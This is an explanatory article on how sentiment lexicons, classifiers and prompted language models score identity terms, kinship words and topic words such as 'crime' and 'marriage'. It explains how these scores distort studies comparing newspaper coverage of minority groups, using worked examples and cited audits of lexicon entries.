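# Bias toward identity terms in sentiment analysis, and how it distorts measures of media coverage of minority groups

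## How sentiment tools score a text, and what bias toward a group means

Sentiment analysis is the automatic estimation of how positive or negative a text is. The field developed around 2000 from work on customer reviews, and its name comes from that work, as Mohammad explains in *Sentiment Analysis* (2020). Social scientists now use it on collections of text too large for people to read, such as decades of newspaper articles, and some use it to compare how the press covers different minority groups.

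Such a comparison assumes that the tool's score depends on how an article presents a group, not on the group's name. But many tools give a text a different score when it contains an identity term, a word or phrase that names a social group or its members, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "Black woman". Part of a measured difference between two groups can then come from the tool rather than from the newspapers' coverage.

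### Three kinds of tool

The oldest kind of tool is the sentiment lexicon, a list of words, each with a fixed positive or negative label. Some lexicons instead give each word a valence, a fixed number for how positive or negative it is. To build VADER, a lexicon that researchers still use widely, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) gathered more than 9,000 candidate words, abbreviations and emoticons and paid ten people to rate each one, out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They dropped every candidate whose average rating was zero or on which the raters disagreed widely, which left just over 7,500 entries. "Good" has a valence of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

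To score a text, the basic method adds up the valences of its words and divides by the number of words:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N) / N

Here N is the number of words in the text, and each v is the valence of one word, which is zero if the word is not in the lexicon. Dividing by N adjusts for length, since a long article has more room for charged words than a short one.

The invented sentence "The hall was not good and the music was great" has ten words, of which only "good" and "great" carry a valence. Adding their VADER values and dividing by the number of words gives (1.9 + 3.1) / 10 = 0.50, as if the sentence praised both the hall and the music. A simple negation rule reverses the sign of a valence that follows "not", which lowers the score to (−1.9 + 3.1) / 10 = 0.12.

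In practice, sentiment tools refine basic word scoring. VADER checks the three words before a charged word for a negation, gives more weight to whatever follows "but", and rescales the total to lie between −1 and 1. Intensifiers usually multiply the score of the word they modify. In an example from *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025), "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies that by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805.

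Most of the arithmetic still ignores grammar. Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four best practices for measuring news sentiment using 'off-the-shelf' dictionaries* that the arithmetic assumes word order does not matter and that more charged words mean more sentiment. They illustrate the problem with a lexicon for product reviews that lists "trump" as a positive word, because of the verb and the card game. The lexicon does not list "Hillary", so "Trump is bad" comes out neutral and "Hillary is bad" comes out negative, although nobody intended a political preference.

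A raw lexicon score also has no natural zero. In *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*, van der Veen and Bleich (2025) set zero at the average tone of a reference corpus, a broad sample of more than 100,000 articles from leading American and British newspapers. They average the results of eight lexicons and express every score in standard deviations, so −1 means one standard deviation more negative than the average newspaper article. They state that no text is objectively neutral. The zero point is a convention that is useful for comparisons.

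The second kind of tool is the trained classifier, a model that assigns a sentiment score or label to a text. It learns which patterns of words go with which labels from examples that people have labeled. A classifier usually beats a lexicon on texts from the same domain as its examples. On 50,000 film reviews, van der Veen and Bleich's averaged lexicons correctly classified reviews as positive or negative about 76 percent of the time, compared with slightly over 90 percent for classifiers trained on those same reviews. But classifiers perform worse on texts unlike their training examples, and a researcher cannot read off which words produced a score, as they quickly can with a lexicon.

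General language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the newest option. The researcher gives the model a text and an instruction (a prompt) to rate it. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026), a study of an AI-driven influence campaign, instructed a model to consider the emotions conveyed by each news article excerpt and any persuasion techniques in it, then rate the excerpt with a single number from 1 to 5. The method scales easily. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) applied one small commercial model to 2.06 million news articles.

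Whether prompted models or trained classifiers do better depends on the language and the models. In *NEPSEE* (2026), a test on Nepali sentences, three commercial models given no training examples scored between 0.882 and 0.896 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, while the best classifier trained on Nepali examples scored 0.877. For Turkish, *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that trained classifiers did better. Neither result directly measures bias, because a tool can label nine sentences in ten correctly and still make most of its errors in the same direction, on sentences that name one group.

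### Three things that "sentiment" may mean

Mohammad gives the example of a speaker, Sarah, who tells someone, "The war in Syria has created a refugee crisis." The words "war" and "crisis" have negative associations. But we can't tell from the sentence what Sarah thinks of refugees, or whether she is sad about the crisis, since she may be a newsreader passing on information. A listener may respond with pity, alarm or indifference.

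"Sentiment" can refer to three different things. Tone is how positive or negative the language of a text is overall, whatever it is directed at. Attitude toward a group is whether the text presents the group itself favourably or unfavourably; researchers who measure attitudes toward a named target call this "stance". The effect on a reader is what someone feels when reading the text, which depends on the reader as well as the words.

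A text's tone can be the opposite of its attitude toward its subject. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is cheerful in tone but hostile to Trump. The reverse is common in writing about minorities. An angry article about an attack on a synagogue has a negative tone but may be entirely sympathetic to Jews.

Buechel and Hahn (2022), in *EmoBank*, had people rate about 10,000 English sentences twice, once for the writer's emotion and once for the emotion the sentence would evoke in an average reader. The two can differ for the same sentence. "Italy defeats France in the World Cup Final" may be neutral for the journalist who wrote it but stir strong feelings in readers in Rome or Paris. Across the whole collection, ratings from the reader's perspective were further from neutral than those from the writer's. Tools trained on different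 sets of these ratings will therefore give somewhat different scores, even if neither tool makes an error.

Lexicons mostly measure tone, but their makers built them for different purposes, few of which involved news. The table draws on descriptions of the best-known lexicons by Chan and colleagues and by Hutto and Gilbert, and on *Crowdsourcing a Word-Emotion Association Lexicon* (2013), which introduced the NRC lexicon.

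| Lexicon | Original use | What an entry records |
|---|---|---|
| General Inquirer | Content analysis of any kind of text | A positive or negative label chosen by researchers |
| LIWC | Inferring a writer's psychological state | Whether the word signals positive or negative emotion |
| ANEW | Psychological research on emotion | How pleasant or unpleasant raters found the word |
| Hu and Liu's opinion lexicon | Product reviews | Whether the word signals a good or bad opinion |
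| NRC lexicon | Detecting emotions in general | Emotions that raters associated with the word |
| VADER | Social media posts | How strongly positive or negative the word is |
| Lexicoder | Political news | Whether the word makes news language positive or negative |

Of these, only Lexicoder was designed for news. The ANEW and NRC entries come close to the third meaning, the effect on a reader, but they record reactions to single words, not to articles. Whichever list a program uses, adding up the entries over a whole text gives a measure of tone, but it doesn't connect a charged word to the person or group it describes.

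What a classifier captures depends on its labels. Film reviews usually take their labels from the reviewer's own rating, so a classifier trained on them captures an attitude toward a film. The competition systems that Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) examined in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* instead estimated the mental state of a tweet's author. Both kinds of system will also score a newspaper article, but it is not obvious what the score refers to. Chan and colleagues point out that a news article can be the joint work of reporters, copy-editors and fact checkers, so it is hard to say whose mental state it would express. They settle for defining news sentiment as the emotions expressed in the article, with no target and no inference about the author.

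A language model measures roughly what the prompt asks for. If the prompt asks only for "sentiment", the model mostly measures tone. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, gave three models of that year the same tweets and prompted them separately for sentiment, emotional valence and stance. The sentiment labels matched the valence labels far better than the stance labels. Burnham concluded that a researcher who wants opinions and asks for sentiment should expect the right label about two times in three at best. Asking for stance directly worked much better in the two larger models. Griswold and colleagues, working with tweets about the 2020 American election, likewise found that language models can pick out the attitude toward one candidate when a tweet mentions both. These models are old by now, but naming the quantity to be measured in the prompt is still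 good advice.

Sentiment is harder to score in news than in reviews. A reviewer writes about one product and wants readers to know the verdict. Journalists often avoid openly evaluative words, and *Towards Target-dependent Sentiment Classification in News Articles* (2021) found that news conveys sentiment about people largely by describing what they do. People also struggle to label such texts. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News* (2013), Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues had annotators label 1,592 newspaper quotations, and the annotators at first agreed on fewer than half. Much of this disagreement was about what they were supposed to label. Agreement rose to 60 percent when the instructions asked only for the sentiment toward the person under discussion, apart from whether the news itself was good or bad. It reached 81 percent when annotators were also told to leave out background knowledge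 and interpretation.

### Bias as a score shift

Bias toward a group, in the sense that matters here, is a property of the tool. The test is to take a sentence, change only the identity term and score both versions:

shift = score(sentence with term A) − score(same sentence with term B)

If both versions express the same sentiment, the shift should be zero. Kiritchenko and Mohammad built their study on this principle. For example, a tool should give "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry" the same score because they describe equal anger. A single non-zero shift may be an accident of wording, so *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of the field, calls a model biased only if its scores differ consistently or significantly between the groups. In practice, researchers average the shift over many sentences.

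For a lexicon the calculation fits on one line. Suppose, with invented values, that a lexicon gives "Muslim" a valence of −1.0 and has no entry for "Christian". "The Muslim teacher gave a great speech" has seven words and scores (−1.0 + 3.1) / 7 = 0.30. The same sentence with "Christian" scores 3.1 / 7 = 0.44. The shift is −0.14, although the speech was equally great. In general, when the two terms have the same number of words, the basic formula gives

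shift = (valence of A − valence of B) / N

The rest of the sentence affects this shift only through its length. Classifiers and language models have no such formula, and swapping the same two terms can shift their scores by different amounts in different sentences.

A positive shift is as much an error as a negative one. If a tool raises the score whenever a text names a group, hostile coverage will look milder than it is, and a researcher may miss the hostility. The sign of the shift also doesn't show which term caused it. A difference of −0.14 between the "Muslim" and "Christian" versions of a sentence could come from a tool that lowers the score for "Muslim" or one that raises it for "Christian". Telling these apart requires a third version of the sentence, with a word such as "local" in the same position.

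A difference in scores shows bias only if both versions of the sentence express the same sentiment. Replacing "gay" with a slur should lower the score, because the slur expresses contempt. A good test pair uses equally neutral descriptive terms in a sentence whose meaning does not depend on which group it names.

Score shift also differs from bias that depends on who wrote the text. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) compared tools of all three kinds on more than a million social media posts whose authors had tagged their own mood. Error rates were consistently higher for men's posts than for women's. This is a serious problem when comparing groups of authors, but the posts need not mention men or women, and swapping identity terms would not reveal the difference in error rates.

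A low score for texts about a group does not by itself show that the tool is biased. Van der Veen and Bleich report that British articles mentioning Muslims or Islam score, on average, about one standard deviation below the newspaper norm. The articles may cover wars and bombings, which call for negative words whoever is involved. They may present Muslims unfavourably. The tool may also lower the score each time an identity term appears. Any of these could produce the same average, but only the third is bias in the tool.

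## Identity terms and family words inside sentiment lexicons

An identity term can shift a text's score if it has an entry in the lexicon, or if it adds to the word count by which the program divides the total. Entries cause most of the distortion. How a group name gets an entry depends on who built the lexicon and what they asked.

### How a group name gets a score

Researchers build many lexicons through crowdsourcing, paying large numbers of people online to answer short questions about words. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a recent example that covers about 55,000 English words and phrases. Raters chose what each term "is often associated with" on a scale from 3 (very positive feelings) to −3 (very negative feelings), with 0 for neither. Mohammad asked for nine raters per term and discarded the answers of anyone who got more than a fifth of the check questions wrong,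 which left about eight per term. A term's valence is its average rating, rescaled to between −1 and 1.

Suppose eight people rate the name of a religious minority. Six choose 0 and two choose −3, so the average is −6 / 8 = −0.75, or −0.25 after rescaling. The word now lowers the score of every text that contains it, even though three quarters of the raters saw nothing negative in it.

The older NRC Emotion Lexicon, from the same Canadian research council, uses votes instead of averages. It gives each word a yes/no label for each of eight emotions and for positive and negative sentiment. Two hostile raters out of eight could not attach a label by themselves. But Mohammad (2020) acknowledges in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment* that a vote can record only how the majority group among the raters sees a word. Yes/no labels also don't record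 strength, so a weak association counts as much as a strong one.

The wording of the question also matters. The 2025 instructions told raters to choose the answer "that most English speakers will agree with" rather than report their own feelings. This makes answers more consistent, and Mohammad thinks it helps somewhat against personal prejudice, though the list may still contain historical associations with identity groups. The instruction could also have the opposite effect, because a rater who thinks well of Muslims but believes that most people don't would have to give a negative answer.

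The same instructions listed "inferiority", "insignificance" and "sickness" among the negative feelings, and "superiority" and "health" among the positive ones. A rater could therefore give a low score to a poor or disabled group without disliking it.

About 95 percent of these raters lived in the United States. When Mohammad randomly split the answers for each word into two halves, the two sets of valences correlated at 0.99. That shows the ratings are repeatable, but a stereotype that most raters share will appear in both halves. Check questions don't catch it either, since they detect careless raters. The choice of raters does matter, because *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance*, which introduced the first version of the list in 2018, found statistically significant differences between demographic groups.

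That first version used best–worst scaling. Raters see several words at a time, usually four, and pick the most positive and the most negative. A word's score depends on how often raters pick it as one or the other. Mohammad (2022), in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*, recommends the method because it gives more consistent results than rating scales. Its drawback for identity terms is that raters cannot answer "neutral". A rater shown "birthday", "sofa", "invoice" and "immigrant" has to pick one as the most negative, and a slight prejudice may be enough to decide the choice. A researcher who sets zero at the middle of the scale assumes that this point separates positive words from negative ones, which lexicon makers who use such comparisons do not claim.

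Some lexicons rely on their authors' judgment. Nielsen labeled every word in AFINN by hand between 2009 and 2011, on a scale from −5 to 5, according to the entry for *AFINN* (Nielsen, 2011). The larger of its two versions from that time has 2,477 words and phrases. Because only one person rated the words, individual differences can't be averaged out, and users can't tell from the scores whether an association is widely shared or personal.

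Other lexicons get some or all of their scores automatically. A program can start from a few seed words of known valence, such as "good" and "nasty", give their synonyms the same score, and repeat. The synonyms usually come from a thesaurus or WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets with the same meaning. WordNet puts "queer" in a set with "odd" and "peculiar", and one of its sets for "black" contains "sinister". A negative score for "odd" can therefore spread to "queer", and a program that stores one score per spelling will apply it to the word in articles about queer people. SentiWordNet, an automatic lexicon, keeps a separate score for each sense of a word, but a researcher who averages those scores again has one score for every use of the word.

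A program can also score words by how often they appear near the seed words in a large collection of text. Mohammad warns that some of these co-occurrences happen by chance. With group names, real patterns can also cause problems. If the collection contains many reports of bombings that mention Muslims, "Muslim" will get a negative score even though nobody has judged the word.

Lexicon builders often combine these methods. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* describes how the MPQA lexicon combined words from earlier lexicons with a list that a program had expanded from known examples, and how all the entries were labeled by hand. Labels are also reused across languages. On the home page of the *NRC Emotion Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2011) offer machine translations into 108 languages, in which each translated word keeps the labels that English speakers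 gave the original.

How a lexicon's makers choose its words matters as much as how they score them. AFINN and VADER contain only words that their makers judged clearly positive or negative, which excluded most identity terms and kinship words. Mohammad intended the 2025 list to cover common English, and added words from a large vocabulary survey if at least 70 percent of respondents knew them. A list built this way is almost certain to include "mother", "immigrant" and "Muslim", and each must be given a sentiment score.

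### Entries for groups and relatives

Zad, Jimenez and Finlayson (2021), in *Hell Hath No Fury?*, reviewed the NRC Emotion Lexicon and found emotion labels on many words they considered neutral. Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023), in *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, looked up terms for sexuality and gender in several lexicons as part of a wider audit. The table combines both papers' findings with the labels for "black" and "white" from *Sentiment Analysis of White & Black Soldiers*, a DSPG Young Scholars Program student project on a wartime survey of American soldiers.

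| Word | Lexicon | Label |
|---|---|---|
| lesbian | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | disgust, sadness |
| mosque | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | anger |
| woman | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | anger |
| black | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | negative, sadness |
| white | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | positive, anticipation, joy, trust |
| aunt | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | trust |
| baby | NRC Emotion Lexicon 0.92 | joy |
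| gay, queer | SentiStrength | negative |
| straight, loving, spirit | VADER and AFINN | positive |

Zad and colleagues report only the emotion labels, so their rows do not show whether a word also counts as positive or negative. The anger label on "mosque" affects a study that counts anger words, while the positive and negative labels on "white" and "black" affect any study that subtracts negative words from positive ones. For example, replacing "black" with "white" in the six-word sentence "The black residents met the mayor" removes one negative word and adds one positive word. This raises the score per word by 2 / 6 = 0.33, whatever labels the other words carry.

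The student project removed words for race before scoring the soldiers' answers. Black soldiers wrote about race more often than white soldiers, so scoring those words would have affected the two groups unequally.

SentiStrength, a tool for short informal texts, treats "gay" and "queer" as negative. As Ungless and colleagues point out, many identity terms are former insults that the groups they describe have since adopted, and an outsider who labels such a word may know it only as an insult.

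The entries in VADER and AFINN are milder and look accidental. AFINN gives "straight" and "spirit" a score of 1 and "loving" a score of 2. "Spirit" is part of "two-spirit", a term for third-gender identities among Native Americans, and "loving" is part of "same gender loving", a term that some Black Americans prefer to "gay". AFINN also gives "Jesus" a score of 1 and has no entry for "Muhammad". Most of these scores favour the groups concerned, but all of them are errors when an article uses the words only to identify someone.

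Numerical ratings, unlike labels, show how far apart two words are. The table *Equations and Concepts Averaged Across Sexes* gives such ratings for affect control theory, a sociological theory of how people's feelings about social roles guide their behaviour. Its ratings of how good or bad a kind of person seems, on a scale from about −4 to 4, resemble the valences in a sentiment lexicon, although the table was not made for scoring texts.

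| Word | What it names | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| athlete | role | 2.15 |
| baby | family or age | 2.10 |
| aunt | family | 1.92 |
| assistant | role | 1.64 |
| baby-sitter | role | 1.57 |
| bachelor | marital status | 1.09 |
| Asian-American | ethnic group | 1.05 |
| applicant | role | 1.04 |
| attorney | role | 0.48 |
| atheist | view of religion | −0.85 |
| alcoholic | person with an addiction | −2.25 |

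Most ordinary words for people in this table have positive ratings. Even "applicant", which conveys very little about a person, is rated 1.04, almost the same as "Asian-American". An identity term rated zero would therefore be well below a typical word for a person. "Atheist" is rated 1.89 points below "applicant" and 2.77 below "aunt".

Kinship words are easy to overlook because nobody thinks of "aunt" as an evaluation. Take a lexicon that gives "aunt" a valence of 1.9, close to the rating above, and suppose that "attack" and "hurt" have −2.0 each and "colleague" has no entry. Two sentences of five words then score as follows:

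"The attack hurt her colleague": (−2.0 − 2.0) / 5 = −0.80

"The attack hurt her aunt": (−2.0 − 2.0 + 1.9) / 5 = −0.42

The kinship word removes almost half of the negative score, though most readers would find the attack on the aunt at least as sad. Reports of violence often quote victims' mothers and brothers, and stories about refugees often follow families. A tool that scores kinship words as positive will therefore make this coverage look milder than coverage that refers to "residents" or "officials".

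### Words with more than one sense

Many of these entries are reasonable for one sense of a word and wrong for another. "Black" can describe a mood, a market or a person. "Straight" is a mild compliment in "straight answer" but a neutral description in "straight couple". Chan and colleagues criticized the positive entry for "trump" in the product-review lexicon, which suits the verb and the card term but not the surname. Mohammad's example is "harry", which is negative as a verb but should not count as a name.

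Mohammad argues that this is usually not much of a problem, because most words have one sense that is far more common than the rest, and raters have that sense in mind. That may well be true of English in general, but the most common sense of a word depends on the texts. In articles selected because they discuss Black Americans, "black" will mostly describe people, even if raters were thinking of the colour or of a black mood. Mohammad advises updating or removing such entries for specialized texts, which surely include newspaper coverage of minorities.

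Many programs make the problem worse by converting all text to lowercase before looking words up, as Chan and colleagues did with more than two million *New York Times* articles. Lowercasing lets a program match "Good" at the start of a sentence with "good" in the lexicon, but it also erases the difference between "Black" and "black", which in many newspapers is now the clearest sign that the word refers to people.

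The NRC Emotion Lexicon has a version of this problem even though its makers distinguished between word senses. Before rating a word, raters had to pick its closest synonym from a short list, which pointed them to a particular meaning. Mohammad's overview page, *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons*, reports about 25,000 senses for 14,182 words. But the version with one entry per word merges these senses, keeping every label that won a majority for any of them, according to a footnote in Mohammad's 2020 paper. A word with three senses can therefore collect labels from all three, and a program using this version applies all of them each time the word appears.

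### How much of the NRC lexicon is faulty

Zad and colleagues sort the faults in this lexicon into three kinds. The largest arises because the lexicon doesn't distinguish between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. For instance, "console" is labeled sadness, which suits the verb, since people console those who are sad, but not the noun, a small table. Their best guess is that several thousand entries have this fault, about a third of those with an emotion label.

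They estimate that at least 600 more entries, or 10 percent, have labels that fit only in particular contexts. One of their examples is "baby", which is labeled with joy. That label fits a birth announcement but not a report on infant deaths.

The remaining fault is plain error, where they could find no ordinary use of the word that supports its label. They estimate that a few hundred entries or more, roughly 5 percent, are errors of this kind, and they count "lesbian" and "mosque" among them, along with "abacus" (labeled trust) and "mountain" (labeled anticipation).

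All three figures are estimates, and the percentages refer to only part of the lexicon. Of its 14,182 words, 9,719 have no emotion label. The other 4,463 become 6,166 entries when split by part of speech, and the estimates of 10 and 5 percent match that total. When two of the researchers later checked all 6,166 entries by hand for a revised lexicon, they judged 2,480 of them (40 percent) to be neutral. This figure also rests on their own judgment, although the two agreed closely.

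Most of the faulty entries have nothing to do with minorities. An unjustified sentiment label on "mountain" adds noise to a study of newspaper coverage, but articles about Muslims and articles about Christians probably mention mountains about equally often. A faulty label on "mosque" can distort the comparison more than many faulty labels on words for furniture and landscape, because "mosque" appears mainly in articles about Muslims.

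Raters associated "mosque" and "woman" with anger, which Zad and colleagues blame on the questions. Raters read each word with no sentence around it and were asked how much it was associated with anger, then with each of the other emotions. They were never asked how much it was *not* associated with anger. The researchers suspect that people therefore searched their memories for something that fitted, and for "woman" recalled the saying about a woman scorned.

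This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by asking a new group of raters more balanced questions. Merging the senses of words may also explain some of the odd entries, such as the six emotions attached to "tree", but it can't explain "mosque", which has only one sense. Either the question led raters to an association they would not otherwise have made, or enough of them really did connect mosques with anger.

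### Identity terms that only add length

An identity term can change a text's score without being in the lexicon. LIWC reports the percentage of words in each of its categories, so a text's length affects its score. Of the terms Ungless and colleagues tested, LIWC labeled only "loving" as positive and none as negative. Sentences about queer people still scored lower on average than sentences about other people, and differences in sentence length accounted for 22.5 percent of the variation in scores.

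The reason is that writers usually name an identity only when it departs from what readers would assume. They may write "a lesbian mayor" but hardly ever "a heterosexual mayor". Here is one of the test sentences in two versions:

"This woman told us all about recent wonderful events": 1 positive word in 9, or 11.1 percent

"This transgender bisexual woman told us all about recent wonderful events": 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent

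Both sentences describe the same wonderful events, but the additional words dilute the positive word. Even a positive lexicon entry may not offset this dilution. "Same gender loving" contains "loving", but sentences with it still scored lower on average than those with "lesbian" or "gay".

Dilution should affect negative words too, though. If "horrible" replaces "wonderful", the longer sentence has a smaller share of negative words, so a score that subtracts the negative share from the positive share would rise toward zero. LIWC uses its own formula to combine the two percentages into a tone score from 0 to 100, and the longer sentences scored lower overall. With subtraction, the length effect could make negative coverage of a minority look slightly less negative.

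The effect also shrinks quickly as texts get longer. If an 800-word article mentions a group ten times and needs two extra words each time, it grows to 820 words and its score moves about 2.4 percent closer to zero. That is negligible next to the effect of a wrong entry for the group's name. Length matters more for headlines, single sentences and short posts.

Some programs avoid the problem by dividing only by the number of words listed in the lexicon, which Mohammad describes as one of two common approaches. "Transgender" and "bisexual" would then affect the score only if the lexicon listed them. But this method also gives each listed word more weight. The sentence about the colleague would score −4.0 / 2 = −2.0 and the one about the aunt −2.1 / 3 = −0.7, so the family word would shift the score by 1.3 instead of 0.38.

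### Mohammad's defence of the lexicons

Mohammad responds to criticism of such entries by saying that a lexicon records the associations people have with words. "Party" is associated with joy but does not mean joy. By the same reasoning, a negative entry for a group describes English speakers' associations rather than the group itself. The 2020 paper calls the entries perceptions rather than correct answers. Both the 2020 and 2022 papers acknowledge that some lexicons give certain demographic groups low valences, and say that such entries can help expose historical injustice.

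This seems to me a sound reply to the charge that a lexicon's makers endorse its stereotypes, to the extent that the raters really held those associations.

It also holds for a researcher who studies the stereotypes themselves. If the makers of a list had removed every uncomfortable answer, the list would be little help in learning how Americans around 2010 felt about the words "black" and "white".

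The reply does not help a researcher who uses the lexicon to measure newspapers, because the program adds the raters' associations to the score of every article that names the group, whatever the journalist wrote. The more accurately the lexicon records a stereotype, the more reliably the program adds it to the score. If raters got their associations from the news, the score may also reflect years of earlier coverage. The entries also stay fixed while attitudes change, which matters for a study that covers several decades. Mohammad mentions interracial relationships, which have far fewer negative associations today than a century ago.

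Studies of how articles affect their readers are a harder case. If many readers feel anger at the word "mosque", a measure of reader response arguably should count that anger. But the result would describe those readers as much as the newspaper, and it would describe them only to the extent that they resemble the people who rated the lexicon's words. Muslim readers presumably respond to the word quite differently.

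The defence also doesn't cover labels that the questions produced. If raters connected "woman" with anger only because someone asked them to look for a connection, the label doesn't reflect what people ordinarily associate with the word. This is the main point on which Mohammad disagrees with Zad and colleagues, who regard many of the labels as mistakes. Only new ratings with differently worded questions could settle it.

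The two sides nearly agree on what users should do. Mohammad advises researchers to look up the most frequent words in their own texts and to remove entries that reflect inappropriate bias before scoring anything. The defence depends on users doing this, so it does not justify applying the lexicon unchanged to articles about minorities and reporting the average score as the tone of the press.

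## Topic words such as marriage and crime, and the gap between tone and attitude

A lexicon can score every word sensibly and still mislead a researcher about how newspapers treat a group. A negative score for "crime" is reasonable, unlike the anger label on "mosque". But newspapers use "crime" both when members of a minority are victims and when they are accused, and the word lowers the score equally in both cases.

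The topic word "crime" both indicates what a text is about and carries valence. A researcher who wants to know a newspaper's attitude toward a group, and not just the tone of its articles, has to separate topic from valence.

### Scores for common topic words

On its scale from −5 to 5, AFINN treats some common topic words as follows.

| Word | AFINN score |
|---|---|
| hate | −3 |
| crime | −3 |
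| murder | −2 |
| protect | 1 |
| discrimination | no entry |
| marriage | no entry |
| family | no entry |

"Murder" has a milder score than "crime" in this list, an oddity that can arise when one person assigns the scores. Hu and Liu's *Opinion Lexicon*, the product-review list, labels "crime", "assault", "attack", "bigotry" and "conservative" as negative. The label for "conservative" may suit a review of a timid design, but it lowers the score of any article that mentions conservative politicians. The file opens with a note that a sentence containing a listed word may express no opinion.

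AFINN leaves out "marriage" and "family", but broader lexicons are likely to give both words positive scores, as they do most kinship words.

### Four short passages

The table shows the basic formula's scores for four invented sentences. The scores in the third column are based on a hypothetical broader lexicon that keeps AFINN's values and adds "marriage" and "family" at 2 each.

| Passage | AFINN | With "marriage" and "family" | Attitude a reader would find |
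|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours lit candles for the beloved gay teacher killed in Friday's hate crime. | −0.46 | −0.46 | Sympathetic to the victim |
| We must protect traditional marriage and the family from gay couples. | 0.09 | 0.45 | Hostile to gay couples |
| The court will hear arguments on same-sex marriage on Tuesday. | 0 | 0.20 | Neutral |
| Police arrested a Muslim man over the murder of a shopkeeper. | −0.45 | −0.45 | No stated opinion, but his religion is named |

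In the first passage, "beloved" adds 3, while "killed", "hate" and "crime" subtract 3 each, so the passage scores (3 − 9) / 13 = −0.46. The score is negative because the words for what the killer did outweigh the only word that describes the teacher's character, which is positive.

The argument against gay couples gets the highest score of the four. With AFINN alone it is barely positive, because "protect" is the only word that adds to its score. Most of the 0.45 comes from "marriage" and "family", which the writer wants to deny to gay couples. The neutral court report also gains 0.20 from its topic words.

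The crime report scores almost the same as the tribute to the teacher, but the right score for it is harder to determine. The sentence makes no claim about Muslims, but if the man's religion is irrelevant to the case, a reader may wonder why the newspaper mentions it. A newspaper that gives a suspect's religion only when he is Muslim is treating Muslims differently. Deleting "Muslim" would change the score only from −0.45 to −0.50, because the sentence would be one word shorter.

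### Topic words in real coverage

In the American debate over same-sex marriage, topic words do little to distinguish the two sides. Pew Research Center's *News Coverage Conveys Strong Momentum for Same-Sex Marriage* (2013) analyzed 488 stories from the weeks around two Supreme Court hearings and counted the statements for and against legalization. It classified a story as supportive or opposed if statements on that side outnumbered those on the other by at least two to one. By this rule, 47 percent of stories were supportive, 9 percent were opposed, and the rest were mixed or neutral.

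Both sides talked about family. Eighteen percent of stories included the argument that same-sex marriage would hurt society or the traditional family, and 12 percent included the argument that it would help marriage and families. The most common argument, in 49 percent of stories, was that marriage is a matter of civil rights. People who make that case have to describe an injustice, so they use negative words. A lawyer for two couples told the Court that California's ban stigmatized gay people and labeled their relationships "second-rate" and "unequal". Opponents could be just as negative. One pastor called same-sex marriage "another nail in the coffin for black families". A lexicon could therefore err in either direction, depending on which arguments a newspaper quoted.

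Pew's figures measure attitudes toward a change in the law, which are not quite the same as attitudes toward gay people. A story could quote mostly opponents of the change and still describe gay couples with respect.

An article's subject also affects its wording. For *Controversy and Sentiment in Online News*, Mejova, Zhang and colleagues (2014) paid Americans to rate how much people disagree about frequent news words. The raters judged "marriage", "crime" and "murder" strongly controversial, and "father" and "beach" not controversial. The researchers then collected articles containing each word from 15 American outlets and used four lexicons to count the emotionally charged words in them. Articles on controversial subjects had a significantly larger share of negative words in 46 of the 60 combinations of outlet and lexicon, and a significantly smaller share in 5.

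Part of this result may be circular, because an article found by searching for "crime" contains "crime", which is a negative word in many lexicons. But Mejova and colleagues point out that there may be few ways to write about shootings or war that are not negative. Coverage of a minority that gets into the news mainly through violence and court cases will have a lower average tone than coverage of one that gets in through festivals and sport, even if journalists treat both groups alike. Researchers who study coverage of Muslims therefore try to control for extremism and foreign news.

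De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, collected more than 10,000 tweets about Orania, a South African community that seeks to preserve Afrikaner culture and language. Sentiment analysis was less accurate on these tweets than on their other material, partly because many open-source sentiment dictionaries give "apartheid" a negative score. For example, a neutral tweet that offered to explain how Orania "was established after the end of apartheid" was rated negative.

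De Smedt and colleagues do not name the dictionaries or count the errors. Neither AFINN nor the negative half of Hu and Liu's list contains "apartheid". In dictionaries that do include the word, a negative score is hard to call wrong, since few people think well of apartheid. But South Africans can hardly discuss their country's politics without the word.

The same entry may affect another of their findings, that tweets attacking Orania were negative more often than tweets defending it. The attackers may well have been angrier, but they may also have mentioned apartheid more often, in which case the dictionary would exaggerate the difference.

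Topic words can distort results even in studies that aren't about minorities. *Bad News or Mad News?* (2015) compared four lexicons on about 55,000 front-page stories and found that negative coverage was linked more to anger than to fear. The link appeared to come from a few foreign policy words in the anger lexicons rather than from angry reporting.

### Removing topic words

The simplest remedy is to leave topic words out of the score. Balahur and colleagues tried this after noticing that their system scored people negatively whenever the news around them was bad, such as during the 2008 financial crisis, even when they were trying to help. Their news monitoring service already sorted articles by subject using lists of search words such as "disaster" and "crisis". They removed any sentiment word that was also on the list for the article's subject and counted only words close to the person's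 name.

Scoring only the words near each mention worked better than scoring the whole text. The best combination of two lexicons, applied to the six words around each mention, classified 82 percent of quotations correctly, compared with 61 percent for a program that called every quotation neutral. Balahur and colleagues concluded that ignoring topic words suits news, although doing so had a substantial effect with some lexicons and none with others.

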